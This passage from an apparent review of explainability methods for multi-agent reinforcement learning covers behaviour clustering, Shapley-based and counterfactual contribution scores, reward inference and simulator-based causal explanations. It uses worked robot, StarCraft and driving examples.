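| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
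| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

We define the distance between two robots as the largest difference between them in any column. This is simpler than a bisimulation metric, which would also compare what happens next. Robots 1 to 3 are at most 0.1 apart, and robots 4 to 6 are at most 0.3 apart. Every robot in the first set is at least 0.6 from every robot in the second. If robots in the same group can be up to 0.3 apart, they form two groups, which an operator could call "robots that give way" and "robots that push ahead".

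In the second group, robots 4 and 5 always stop for a person, and robot 6 fails to stop three times in ten. The group's average probability of stopping is 0.9, so an operator who sees only the average might conclude that each robot fails one time in ten. Lowering the limit to 0.2 would put robot 6 in a group of its own.

The choice of distance measure matters as much as the limit. Suppose the distance is the average difference over all steps instead of the largest difference, and people are in front of the robots in only 1% of steps. Robot 6's failure to stop would then add only 0.003 to its distance from robots 4 and 5, so almost any limit would hide it.

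Robots grouped by their probabilities also do not necessarily act together. If robots 1 to 3 each meet another robot and decide independently, all three stop in about 65% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). The explanation "the first group stops" would be wrong in the other 35%.

### Patterns in StarCraft battles

Some researchers have recently looked for patterns over periods shorter than a whole episode. Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, present PEIM, which displays each agent's recent decisions and the features that influenced them. They applied it to trained teams in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. The records showed individual patterns, such as fleeing and choosing targets, and collective ones, such as grouping and focus fire (several units attacking the same enemy).

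StarCraft players already knew these names, which makes the patterns easy to recognise but also easy to imagine where they don't exist. If five units each attack one of five enemies at random, at least two will share a target about 96% of the time, so counting every shared target as focus fire would find it almost everywhere. At least four will share a target only about 3% of the time. Comparing how often a pattern occurs with how often it would occur under random choices would help an operator judge whether the name describes coordination.

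PEIM uses local explanations, which concern individual decisions. Low health, for example, may lead a unit to flee, but several units fleeing for that reason may not be coordinating. Researchers could test for coordination by changing what one unit does and checking whether the others respond.

### Policy graphs for two cooks

Building a policy graph requires predicates but no list of tasks. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) presents such graphs for pairs of agents that cook and deliver soup in the game Overcooked. Each graph describes one agent. Like the graphs behind Boggess and colleagues' summaries, it connects abstract states with arrows for actions. The predicates that describe these states include what the agent is holding and whether the soup is ready. The probabilities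 on the arrows leaving a state add up to 1, so the graph shows how often the agent chooses each action in that state.

The researchers chose ten predicates whose values allow 37,324,800 combinations. With 1,500 episodes per kitchen, the largest graph contained 8,566 of them. The graph provides answers to the same three types of question as the methods of Hayes and Shah and of Boggess and colleagues, but some answers are hard to use. For the question of when an agent performs the action "interact", the software listed 159 states. In one "why not" example, the agent went left instead of up, and even the researchers found the reason unclear.

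Policy graphs are easier to check than clusters. The researchers built a surrogate agent that chooses its actions from the graph, let it play 500 episodes and compared its rewards with the trained agent's. If the graph left out something important, the surrogate should perform worse. In a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, the surrogates needed a predicate for the partner's direction to perform well. In most other kitchens, they didn't need predicates about the partner.

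But a similar reward does not guarantee similar behaviour. In two kitchens, surrogates that always took the most probable action earned more than the trained agents, so their graphs described somewhat different, more successful behaviour. Domènech i Vila and colleagues also report an earlier test with a single agent balancing a pole on a cart. The surrogate succeeded in 78.16% of runs and the trained agent in 78.65%, but the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) raises another limitation, which is that answers from such graphs concern immediate results and leave out the agent's goals.

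### How many clusters, and what to call them

The number of clusters, like the length of an interval, determines how detailed a description is. In HalfCheetah, Omidshafiei and colleagues found that longer codes tended to produce more joint clusters. In the hill task, they divided the joint codes into four, eight and 16 clusters, and the average spread within a cluster was 0.46, 0.31 and 0.17 respectively. The average spread cannot be used to identify the right number of clusters, because it generally falls as clusters become smaller and would be zero if every trajectory had its own cluster.

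*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also learns codes from the trajectories of agents playing together, and uses silhouette analysis to choose the number of clusters. Its purpose is to train an agent that can work with each type of partner. The silhouette of a trajectory is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A value close to 1 means that the trajectory fits its cluster well. The software chooses the number of clusters with the highest average.

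The same formula can compare groupings of the six delivery robots. With two groups, the average silhouette is about 0.79. Putting robot 6 in a third group reduces it to about 0.67, because a group with one member has a silhouette of zero by convention. Choosing the grouping with the higher average would therefore hide the robot most likely to hit someone. The silhouette measures only how clearly the groups separate, so it doesn't account for how serious the differences within a group are.

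People can also expect too few behaviours. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports twelve clusters in a simulated robot-arm task for which the designers had defined six behaviours. When the researchers compared the angles across 50 recorded runs per agent, they consistently found two strategies for each behaviour. Another method, which assumed six clusters, had merged them. Whether an operator needs all twelve depends on whether the two strategies have different consequences, for instance if one swings the arm through a space where people stand. The test involved single agents, and a team of five with two strategies each could have up to 32 combinations.

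The same question of granularity applies to names. In hide-and-seek, the codes for ramp defence were slightly closer to those for fort building than to those for ramp use. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that the seekers had trouble finding the hiders during both ramp defence and fort building. "Keeping the seekers out" would be an accurate name for both, but an operator who had to protect the ramps would need the narrower names. Checking whether such human names match the coordination the agents learned requires a separate test.

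Developers can check a name by giving it to people who have not seen the clusters and asking them to sort new episodes. If they put most episodes where the software does, the name describes something visible in the behaviour. Episodes they sort differently would show where the name is too broad or the cluster mixes several patterns. The display could add the largest exception to each name, for example "robots that push ahead; stop for people 90% of the time (robot 6: 70%)".

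## Measuring how much each agent contributed

An operator may need to know how much each agent adds to the result to decide which robot to repair first or which one the team can spare. Clusters and their names describe only how agents behave, and a shared reward does not show individual contributions because every agent receives the same number.

Researchers simulate what the team would have achieved if some agents had been absent or had acted differently, and use the differences to score each agent's contribution. Such counterfactual simulations can also help to infer agents' aims, but this section covers only their use in dividing credit for a result.

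### Dividing the value of a rescue

Many of these methods build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payout among players. A coalition is any subset of the team, including the empty set and the whole team, and v(S) is the result that coalition S achieves. The Shapley value of agent i in a team of n agents is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

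where the sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the amount that agent i adds to the coalition. The first is a weight: if the agents join the team one by one in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S join before agent i.

Suppose a rescue is worth 1 and requires the flying robot and at least one of two ground robots. The three robots can join the team in six orders.

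| Order of joining | Robot that makes the rescue possible |
|---|---|
| Flying, ground 1, ground 2 | Ground 1 |
| Flying, ground 2, ground 1 | Ground 2 |
| Ground 1, flying, ground 2 | Flying |
| Ground 1, ground 2, flying | Flying |
| Ground 2, flying, ground 1 | Flying |
| Ground 2, ground 1, flying | Flying |

The flying robot makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each ground robot makes the difference in one order, so its value is 1/6. The three values add up to 1, the worth of the rescue.

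A simpler method removes one agent at a time from the full team and records how much the team's performance drops. The rescue fails without the flying robot, so that robot scores 1. If either ground robot is missing, the other takes its place, so both score 0. An operator could wrongly conclude from these scores that the flying robot needs no ground robot.

Removal scores can also add up to more than the result. If moving an obstacle takes two ground robots, removing either one makes the task fail, so each scores 1 for a task worth 1. Their Shapley values are 1/2 each.

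However, Shapley values do not show who did the work. Ground robot 1 might carry out every rescue while ground robot 2 waits at its charging point, ready to step in. Both would still have a value of 1/6, because either could complete the team. To see how the work was divided, the operator would need a task summary.

### The cost of counting coalitions

A team of n agents has 2ⁿ possible coalitions, which is eight for three robots and 524,288 for 19 agents. If chance affects the task, evaluating each coalition also takes many simulated episodes.

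In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) proposed sampling the coalitions, an early way to reduce this computation. For each agent, their software draws a random coalition, simulates one episode with the agent and one without it, and records the difference in the team's reward. It repeats this M times and averages the differences, which takes 2Mn episodes for n agents.

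With five agents and M = 1,000, the calculation took about ten hours on a six-core computer, or 3.6 seconds per episode. At that speed, the calculation for 19 agents would take about 38 hours, while simulating every coalition of those agents 1,000 times would take about 60 years.

The published description states only that the coalitions are random, but the scores depend on how the software draws them. If every coalition is equally likely, the flying robot in the rescue example scores 3/4 and each ground robot 1/4, which adds up to 1.25 for a rescue worth 1. To estimate Shapley values, the software should instead draw a random joining order and use the agents before agent i as the coalition.

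Heuillet and colleagues compared sampled contribution scores with exact ones for three predators chasing one prey. When the predators were equally fast, the difference averaged 5%. When their speeds differed, it averaged 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose exact score was close to zero. The predators ranked in the same order by score as by number of catches.

The researchers also scored six agents' contributions in Harvest, a game where agents pick apples but must not strip the trees bare. The sixth agent scored close to zero, and the researchers saw it wandering around without picking anything. The team's reward stayed at about 450 when they removed that agent, so the score had correctly identified an agent the team could spare.

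### What an absent agent does

Most simulators cannot remove an agent in the middle of a run, so researchers usually leave it in place and change its actions. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes: doing nothing, acting at random and copying another coalition member's actions. In Harvest, the contribution scores based on doing nothing and on copying differed by an average of 73.1 reward units. If the six scores based on doing nothing add up to the team's reward of 450, their average is 75, so the average difference between the two substitutes is almost as large as the average score.

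The researchers preferred having the agent do nothing to having it act at random, because random actions can strip trees or run the agent into the edge of the map. But an idle agent can also get in the way. Suppose a robot has stopped in a narrow corridor that the others need. If it disappeared, the team would succeed, so its score would be 0. If it stayed idle, the team would fail, so its score would be 1. Random actions might move it aside, so its score would be in between.

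If an agent's contribution is measured by how the team performs when that agent is absent, an operator needs to know what "absent" means. "The team loses 30% of its reward if robot 4 stops where it is" is usable because it includes the condition, which "robot 4 contributes 30%" leaves out.

A score can also be negative if the team does better with the substitute than with the agent. When *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) replaced one of two predators with an agent that acted at random, the average reward rose from 0 to 8.33. A negative score could alert an operator to a robot that hinders its team.

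The rest of the evidence for MACIE is weak because it comes from teams of two or three agents with hand-set policies, and some of the figures conflict. For a task with two agents, Weinberg reports Shapley values of 4.87 and 5.33 and contrasts them with scores of 4.20 and 5.80 from replacing one agent at a time. Elsewhere in the same paper, 4.87 and 5.33 are the losses from replacing one agent at a time.

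### Scores for single steps

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, reduced the cost further by going back to removing one agent at a time, but for one step rather than a whole episode. At each step, the software makes a copy of the simulator for each agent. In agent i's copy, that agent does nothing for one step while the others act as usual. Its importance is the average loss

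(1/T) Σ (rₜ − rₜ,₋ᵢ)

where T is the number of steps, rₜ is the team's real reward at step t and rₜ,₋ᵢ is the reward in the copy. The cost grows in proportion to the number of agents. The researchers timed the method on teams of up to 50, whereas exact Shapley values took about two hours for a single step with 20 agents.

In foraging and warehouse tasks with four agents, the scores correlated strongly with exact Shapley values. In another foraging test, the scores correctly ranked three agents with fixed skill levels of 1, 2 and 3.

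The method still compares only the full team with the team minus one agent, as Mahjoub and colleagues acknowledge. If all three robots in the rescue example reach the victim and act together, the scores for that step are 1, 0 and 0. The formula also counts only rewards that arrive in the same step. In the warehouse, the team earns a reward when a robot delivers a shelf, so a robot scores zero for moving aside to let another pass.

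Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a step-by-step score that needs no reward. It measures how one agent's action changes the certainty of the others' decisions. An agent's certainty is

log |A| − H

where |A| is the number of actions it can choose from and H is the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over those actions. Certainty is zero if all actions are equally likely and highest if the agent always picks the same one. The software applies the agents' actions one at a time in random order. After each action, it credits the agent with the change in certainty of those whose actions it has not yet applied.

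In a foraging task, all agents had to stand around the same apple to collect it. When one agent moved below an apple, the others became more certain where to go, and their expected reward rose. In a game of tag, the prey also became more certain as predators approached, but probably because fleeing was the only sensible choice. An operator who saw only the certainty score might mistake the chase for cooperation.

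### EMAI: learning whose actions can be random

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents EMAI, a method that trains a second team of masking agents, one for each original agent, to find out which agents matter at each step. Each masking agent sees the same observation as its original agent and either keeps that agent's action or replaces it with a random one. The original policies stay fixed.

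The masking agents learn to change as many actions as possible without changing the team's result. Their main objective is to minimise

| J(π) − J(π_mask) |

where J(π) is the original team's expected reward, estimated from 500 games, and J(π_mask) is its expected reward with the random actions. On its own, this objective has a trivial solution, which is to leave every action alone. The masking agents therefore also receive a small reward β for each action they replace. After training, a low probability of replacement means that the agent is important at that step.

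The masking agents train together because an action's effect may depend on what other agents do or appear only later. Each masking agent learns the value of its two choices, and a central network combines these values into one for the whole team. The network uses only non-negative weights, so that the best choice for each masking agent is also the best for the team. Once trained, each masking agent needs only its own observation. EMAI does not use the internals of the original policies, but training requires a simulator.

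In the rescue example, the masking agents could make either ground robot act at random without losing the rescue, but not both. EMAI can therefore detect that the team needs a ground robot, while removing one agent at a time cannot. However, the masking agents might let ground robot 1 act normally after one training run and ground robot 2 after another. The operator would then see one robot rated important and the other unimportant, although the two are interchangeable.

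Because the objective uses an absolute difference, it can also rate a harmful agent as important. If replacing an agent's actions with random ones would improve the team's result, the replacement still moves the reward away from J(π). An operator who took "important" to mean "useful" might then protect a robot that needs repair.

### Fidelity and repairs in seven tasks

Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. The team in the largest battle had 27 agents, more than in any test by Boggess and colleagues.

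To test the scores, they gave a random action to the agent ranked most important at each step and measured how much the reward changed. They divided this by the change when they picked the agent at random:

fidelity = | R_e − R_o | / | R_r − R_o |

Here R_o is the original reward, R_e is the reward after changing the top-ranked agent's actions, and R_r is the reward after changing a randomly picked agent's actions. Suppose the team normally earns 20, but earns 14 after the first change and 16 after the second. The fidelity is then (20 − 14) / (20 − 16) = 1.5. A value of 1 means that the ranking is no better than chance.

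EMAI had the highest fidelity in all seven tasks, improving on three other methods by 11% to 118%. One of these, StateMask, learns a mask for a single agent and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The other two used learned value estimates and the gradients of the policy network. With 27 agents, all three scored close to 1 or below it, so operators may learn almost nothing about a large team from methods that work for small ones. The test somewhat favours masks, because it measures the effect of random actions, which is what EMAI learns to predict.

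Chen and colleagues also used the rankings to repair policies. They collected the observations and actions of important agents from high-reward episodes. In new episodes, the software searched this collection for observations similar to the top-ranked agent's current one. If it found a similar observation paired with a different action, it replaced the agent's action with that one. The table shows the average change in reward over 500 episodes, with the standard deviation for EMAI in brackets.

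| Task | Best of the other methods | EMAI |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 9 mixed units | +0.37 | +0.75 (0.24) |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | +0.71 | +0.92 (0.56) |
| StarCraft, 27 marines | +0.90 | +1.11 (0.12) |
| Football, counter-attack | +0.07 | +1.44 (0.50) |
| Football, three against one and a keeper | +0.03 | +0.33 (0.41) |
| Navigation, spreading out | +10.56 | +12.57 (0.77) |
| Navigation with communication | +0.24 | +0.72 (1.11) |

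Repairs guided by EMAI produced the largest improvement in every task, but the ranking mattered more in some tasks than in others. In the battle with 27 marines, repairs guided by the other methods gained between 0.84 and 0.90, even though their rankings were about as good as chance. Much of that gain probably came from reusing successful actions, whichever agent received them. In the counter-attack, only EMAI brought a substantial improvement. Repairing a randomly picked agent would have separated the effect of the ranking from the effect of reusing actions, but the published comparison does not include this test.

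A more recent method, *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), learns masks while the agents are still training. The agents share the states in which they have already tried random actions, so that others can explore different ones. In a football scenario with three players against one opponent and a keeper, taking random actions in the states it marked as critical reduced the reward by 3.25, compared with 2.00 for EMAI, averaged over three training runs.

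The larger drop is weaker evidence of a better explanation than it appears, because MAGIC-MASK changes how the agents train. The drop may partly reflect a different policy that copes less well with random actions. Maliha and Hougen also interpret the measure inconsistently, treating a large drop as a sign that the method has found critical states but later crediting the method with smaller drops and more robust agents.

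### What a score tells an operator

Contribution scores rank agents at one moment or over an episode, but they don't show why an agent mattered or what it was trying to do. In the battle with 27 marines, EMAI marked the units at the edges of the formation as important. Chen and colleagues explain that these units spread out to surround the enemy and divide its fire. That explanation is useful, but it came from people who watched the battle and knew the game, not from the scores.

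Importance scores can leave it unclear why one algorithm outperforms another, as two analyses of the same foraging task show. Both compare the training algorithms MAA2C and MAPPO, and MAA2C performed better. Mahjoub and colleagues found that MAA2C's agents had more equal importance scores and suggest that they cooperated better. Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, measured how the policies changed during training and suggest that MAPPO settled too early on a poor policy. Both explanations may be right, but each is based on a single training run of three agents, and equal scores could result from good performance rather than cause it.

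Averaging over time can also hide a decisive action. Suppose one robot adds 0.02 to the reward at each of 60 steps, while another adds 1 at step 14 and nothing at the other steps. Their averages are 0.020 and 0.017, so the robot that took the decisive action ranks lower.

The football results of Selmonaj and colleagues show a similar loss of detail. Just before a goal in one match, teammates made the player with the ball more certain to shoot, while opponents had the opposite effect. On average over 50 matches, neither side noticeably affected that certainty. Heuillet and colleagues likewise warn that their Shapley values cannot explain a particular episode or action.

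Low scores can be especially misleading when a plan involves sacrifice. In one StarCraft-like battle that Mahjoub and colleagues studied, the best strategy requires some marines to die early. They earn nothing for the team afterwards, so their average importance scores are low. An operator who withdrew them because of their scores could lose the battle.

For larger teams, developers could score groups instead of individual agents. Dividing two hundred robots into ten groups would leave only 1,024 possible coalitions. Weinberg suggests this for teams of ten or more. But a group's score, like the delivery robots' group average, could hide a single faulty robot.

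There is little evidence about how people use any of these scores. Chen and colleagues showed 36 people replays in which different methods had marked the important agents. Of these people, 75% found EMAI's markings closer to their intuition, and 58% thought EMAI helped to identify flaws in the team's strategy. The study collected opinions about the markings but did not test whether participants understood the team better. Matching intuition is also a doubtful advantage, since in football EMAI often marked the player with the ball, whom most viewers would have picked anyway. Maliha and Hougen plan studies with people but have not reported any.

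A better test would ask participants to make a decision that has a right answer, such as which robots they can withdraw without making the rescue fail. Even exact Shapley values might not be enough for this. An operator cannot tell from the scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 that the rescue would succeed without one ground robot but fail without both. If a simulator is available, the operator could instead run the team without the robots in question. This requires testing one coalition instead of 2ⁿ and gives the operator a result they can act on, such as that the rescue fails if they withdraw both ground robots.

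## Inferring what the agents prefer and aim at

An operator who knows which robots a rescue depends on may still be unable to predict what the team will do in a new situation. Knowing the agents' preferences and aims would help. Language-model agents sometimes mention motives in their messages, but for robots trained by reinforcement learning, the operator has only a record of states and actions, and several different aims could explain the same record.

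### Why two robots keep apart

Suppose two robots search a hall. In every recorded episode, robot 1 stays in the west half and robot 2 in the east half. At least three aims would explain this:

- Each robot searches wherever it can, but keeps its distance from the other to avoid a collision.
- The robots divide the work, so neither searches where the other is already searching.
- Each robot keeps to its own half, whatever the other does.

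Under the first two aims, robot 1 does not prefer the west half itself. It is there only because robot 2 is in the east, and robot 2 may be in the east only because robot 1 is in the west.

To tell these aims apart, the operator needs a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. More recordings of the same kind would not help. The table shows what robot 1 should do under each aim if something happens to robot 2 before it has searched the east half.

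| Aim of robot 1 | Robot 2 leaves the hall | Robot 2 breaks down in the east half |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Searches the whole east half | Searches the east half except near robot 2 |
| Divide the work | Searches the whole east half | Searches the east half right up to robot 2 |
| Keep to its own half | Stays in the west half | Stays in the west half |

The operator can tell all three aims apart by switching robot 2 off and leaving it in place, but cannot tell the first two apart by removing it. The operator should repeat the test with the roles reversed, because robot 2 might follow a fixed route and leave robot 1 to do all the avoiding.

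The result could still mislead. If the robots never met a broken-down partner during training, robot 1's response might be arbitrary, so several positions for robot 2 would be worth trying. A robot can also combine aims, for instance by dividing the work while keeping half a metre away from its partner. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) plans methods for agents that pursue several intentions at once and introduces a first step for extracting their priorities from observed behaviour.

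### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, but behaviour may not determine the reward, even for a single agent. This is called the identifiability problem. For example, a reward of zero in every situation fits any record of behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

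A second agent makes the problem worse, as *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The paper studies two agents at an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own policy. The agents also receive a bonus for varying their actions, so they choose better actions more often but not always. In a task with a single step, agent 1 chooses action a with a probability proportional to

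exp( Σ ν(b) r(a, b) / λ )

where the sum covers agent 2's possible actions b. Here ν(b) is the probability that agent 2 chooses b, r(a, b) is agent 1's reward for that pair of actions, and λ is the weight of the bonus. Agent 1's behaviour depends only on its average reward over agent 2's actions. The paper concludes that the theory for single agents can recover this average, but not the reward for each pair of actions.

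For example, suppose robot 1 can enter a corridor or wait, and waiting always earns 0. Robot 2 enters the corridor half the time, and λ is 1. The table shows two possible rewards for robot 1.

| Possible reward for entering | Corridor empty | Robot 2 enters too | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to robot 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strongly averse to meeting robot 2 | 14 | −10 | 2 |

With either reward, robot 1 enters the corridor 88% of the time. Suppose an operator redirects robot 2, which then enters the corridor 90% of the time, and robot 1 continues to learn. Robot 1 will still enter 88% of the time if it is indifferent, but if it is averse, its average reward for entering falls to −7.6 and it will enter about once in 2,000 opportunities. The operator could not have predicted which would happen from the earlier record, however long it was.

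Observing robot 1 with partners that have different habits would provide more information. In this example, the averages for two partners are enough to calculate both rewards. Longer tasks have more unknowns, because an action also affects the rewards agents can get later.

The paper describes the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the behaviour, rather than trying to find the one true reward. For an operator, this set would be most useful for finding situations where its rewards predict different actions, such as the case of the broken-down robot in the hall.

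### Preference or lack of ability

Behaviour also depends on what an agent has learned. A robot that always goes to the victim before the fire may favour the victim, or it may never have learned to fight fires. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) present a way to separate preference from ability when comparing two policies.

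Their software runs policy A and stops whenever policy B would choose a different action. From that point it follows each policy separately for up to ten steps, then returns to policy A. It attributes the disagreement to preference if three conditions hold:

- The policies are confident in their choices, with an average confidence above 0.8.
- They give the situation where they disagree a similar value, within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
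- They give similar values, again within 0.1, to the situations they reach.

The value is the policy's own estimate of future reward. The third condition is meant to exclude differences in ability, because a less capable policy should usually end up in states to which it assigns a lower value.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on an automated car that has to merge into a lane occupied by another car. A cautious policy slowed down and merged behind the other car. The researchers trained more policies with increasing rewards for progress along the road, and compared each with the cautious one over 1,000 episodes.

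| Weight of progress in the reward | Disagreements with cautious policy | Attributed to preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

These results match how the cars drove. With a weight of 1, the car merged behind the other one, as the cautious car did. With higher weights, it sped up and merged in front.

The researchers also compared pairs of policies trained on the same reward, and fully trained policies with ones trained for a tenth as long. Each comparison produced between 1,843 and 3,000 disagreements, and the software attributed none of them to preference. Counting disagreements alone would therefore be a poor way to tell whether two policies have different priorities.

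The undertrained policies were an easy test because they had learned no meaningful strategy. A policy that is only somewhat worse would be harder to detect, especially if it overestimates its results, because each policy's own estimates are used to evaluate the situation it reached.

The confidence measure also depends on the scale of the reward. The softmax function turns the actions' values into proportions that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of these. If one of the car's five actions is worth 3 points more than each of the others, the confidence is 0.83. That passes the threshold, although 3 points is tiny in a task that awards 1,000 for merging. If the software first rescaled the values to between 0 and 1, the confidence could not exceed about 0.40, and no disagreement would pass. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the chosen thresholds.

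To produce an explanation, the software compares the situations the two policies reach and lists the features that differ significantly. In the printed example, the cautious policy prefers smaller values of x, y, h and v and a larger value of u. These variables are the car's position, heading, speed and steering angle. An operator would understand "slows down and stays behind the other car" much more easily, but a person would have to write that description.

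Gajcin and colleagues justify comparing policies partly on the grounds that people tend to prefer contrasts, but they did not test their explanations with people. A user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found no general preference for contrastive explanations of whole policies. Participants preferred complete explanations, by at least one measure, when these were as short as the contrastive ones or shorter. When the contrastive explanations were much shorter, there was no significant difference.

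The method would need changes for teams. The other car in the test drives straight at a constant speed, so it never responds to the learning car. In a team, changing one robot's policy also changes what its partners do, so the result after ten steps also reflects the partners' abilities. The software could keep the partners' actions fixed, but a robot that depends on cooperation might then look incapable.

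### Decisions that weigh several people's wishes

Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, argue that explanations matter even more for systems that must balance several people's wishes than for image classifiers. Everyone agrees that a classifier should be accurate, but the goal of a system that assigns shared taxis or working hours depends partly on other people's preferences, which the person affected usually does not know.

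In one of their examples, Bob shares a taxi with Alice and is annoyed that it drops her off first. The system could appeal to fairness by telling him that her stop adds only five minutes to his trip, while dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers. It could also reduce envy by telling him that Alice pays $30 and he pays $25. Telling him that she has a class to teach at 8 am might satisfy him most, but it would reveal something she may want to keep private.

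A second example concerns two teachers who share a classroom and need four hours each.

| Teacher | Preferred hours | Other possible hours | Assigned hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 am–2 pm | 8–10 am | 8 am–12 pm |
| Bob | 10 am–3 pm | 9–10 am, 3–4 pm | 12–4 pm |

If each teacher's hours must be consecutive, this is the only possible timetable. The system could tell Alice this without mentioning Bob's hours. But Alice knows she could have taught from 9 am to 1 pm, so she could work out that Bob is unavailable for some of the time between 1 and 5 pm. A truthful explanation can reveal private information even if it leaves out the other person's preferences.

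The timetable also gives Bob three of his preferred hours but Alice only two of hers. "Both teachers received at least two preferred hours" would be true and sound fair, but it would hide this difference.

Kraus and colleagues propose software that generates several possible explanations, predicts how each would affect the user's satisfaction, and chooses the best. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. They assume that the explanations are true and list concealing information as an ethical problem.

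Choosing explanations by how well they satisfy the recipient is risky when the recipient is an operator. Bob might be content to hear that sharing the taxi saves him $10, but the operator needs to know how the system weighs the passengers' wishes and whether some passengers repeatedly lose out. If the weights come from training, the operator would have to estimate them from past decisions, and several sets of weights could fit those decisions.

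### Finding causes in simulated alternatives

An operator can ask which conditions led to a single decision without first inferring the agent's whole reward. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that answers such questions by simulating what else could have happened.

In one example, an automated car changes lanes after another car cuts in front of it and slows down. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates many possible continuations. It then compares the continuations in which the automated car changes lanes with those in which it doesn't, and uses the comparison to produce two types of explanation.

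A teleological explanation gives the purpose of an action. For each component of the car's reward, such as travel time or avoiding collisions, the software takes the average over the runs with the lane change and subtracts the average over the runs without it. It ranks the component with the largest difference first. If the trip takes 20 seconds with the lane change and 28 without it, and the other components barely differ, the explanation is that the car changed lanes to arrive sooner. The ranking requires a common scale, because otherwise measuring travel time in milliseconds instead of seconds would make it look more important.

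A mechanistic explanation describes what caused the action. The software divides the runs into time intervals and trains a simple classifier to predict the lane change from what the other vehicles did in each interval. The explanation gives the features that most influenced this prediction, for example that the other car was slower and braking.

This procedure follows a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas, which holds that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and choose the causes that correlate most consistently with the outcome.

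However, events can occur together without one causing the other. Suppose that whenever the car in front brakes, the automated car changes lanes and a third car behind it brakes too. The third car's braking would help predict the lane change without causing it. CEMA could mistake that braking for a cause because it lets the simulated vehicles behave as they normally would. To test the third car's influence, the software would have to change that car's behaviour while leaving the rest alone.

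The teleological part also starts with reward components specified in advance. It can show that a lane change saves time, but it can't reveal an aim that those components leave out. The time saved might also be a side effect of keeping a safe distance.

Gyevnar and colleagues report that CEMA identified the same causes as experts in simulated driving scenarios, even with many other vehicles present. Its answers remained correct when the researchers varied the number of simulations and the accuracy of the model. In a user study, participants rated its explanations at least as highly as good ones written by people. The explanations also increased participants' trust in automated cars, which is helpful only if the cars are trustworthy.

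### A language model that questions the simulator

AXIS, a later method, changes the agents' behaviour directly. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose which changes to try. The model can use four types of query.

| Query | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| add | Adds an agent with a given start and destination | Add a car that is approaching the junction |
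| remove | Removes an agent from the start of the simulation | Run the scene without vehicle 1 |
| whatif | Makes an agent carry out a manoeuvre at a given time | Make vehicle 0 stay in its lane at step 40 |
| what | Reports an agent's state and action at a given time | Report what vehicle 1 was doing at step 40 |

The language model receives the user's question and a written description of the scene. In each round it chooses a query, the simulator runs it, and the software turns the results into text. The model then drafts an explanation. It can stop early if it needs no more information, and it writes a final answer after at most ten rounds.

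A user asked why vehicle 0 had changed lanes to the left. When the language model removed vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. When it made vehicle 0 stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, safety and efficiency fell. A further query showed that vehicle 2 was giving way and had no influence. The final answer was that vehicle 1 had moved into vehicle 0's path and slowed it down.

Without the simulator, the language model GPT-4.1 wrongly explained that vehicle 1 had created space by moving ahead. That answer was plausible, so an operator could easily have accepted it.

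The same queries could test the robots in the hall. A whatif query that stopped robot 2 in the east half would show how close robot 1 will come to it while searching.

### Results in ten driving scenarios

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. In five scenarios all the vehicles drove normally, two included a vehicle that behaved irrationally, and three included vehicles hidden from others. The vehicles used planning algorithms instead of policies learned by reinforcement learning, so the results are only indirect evidence about trained teams.

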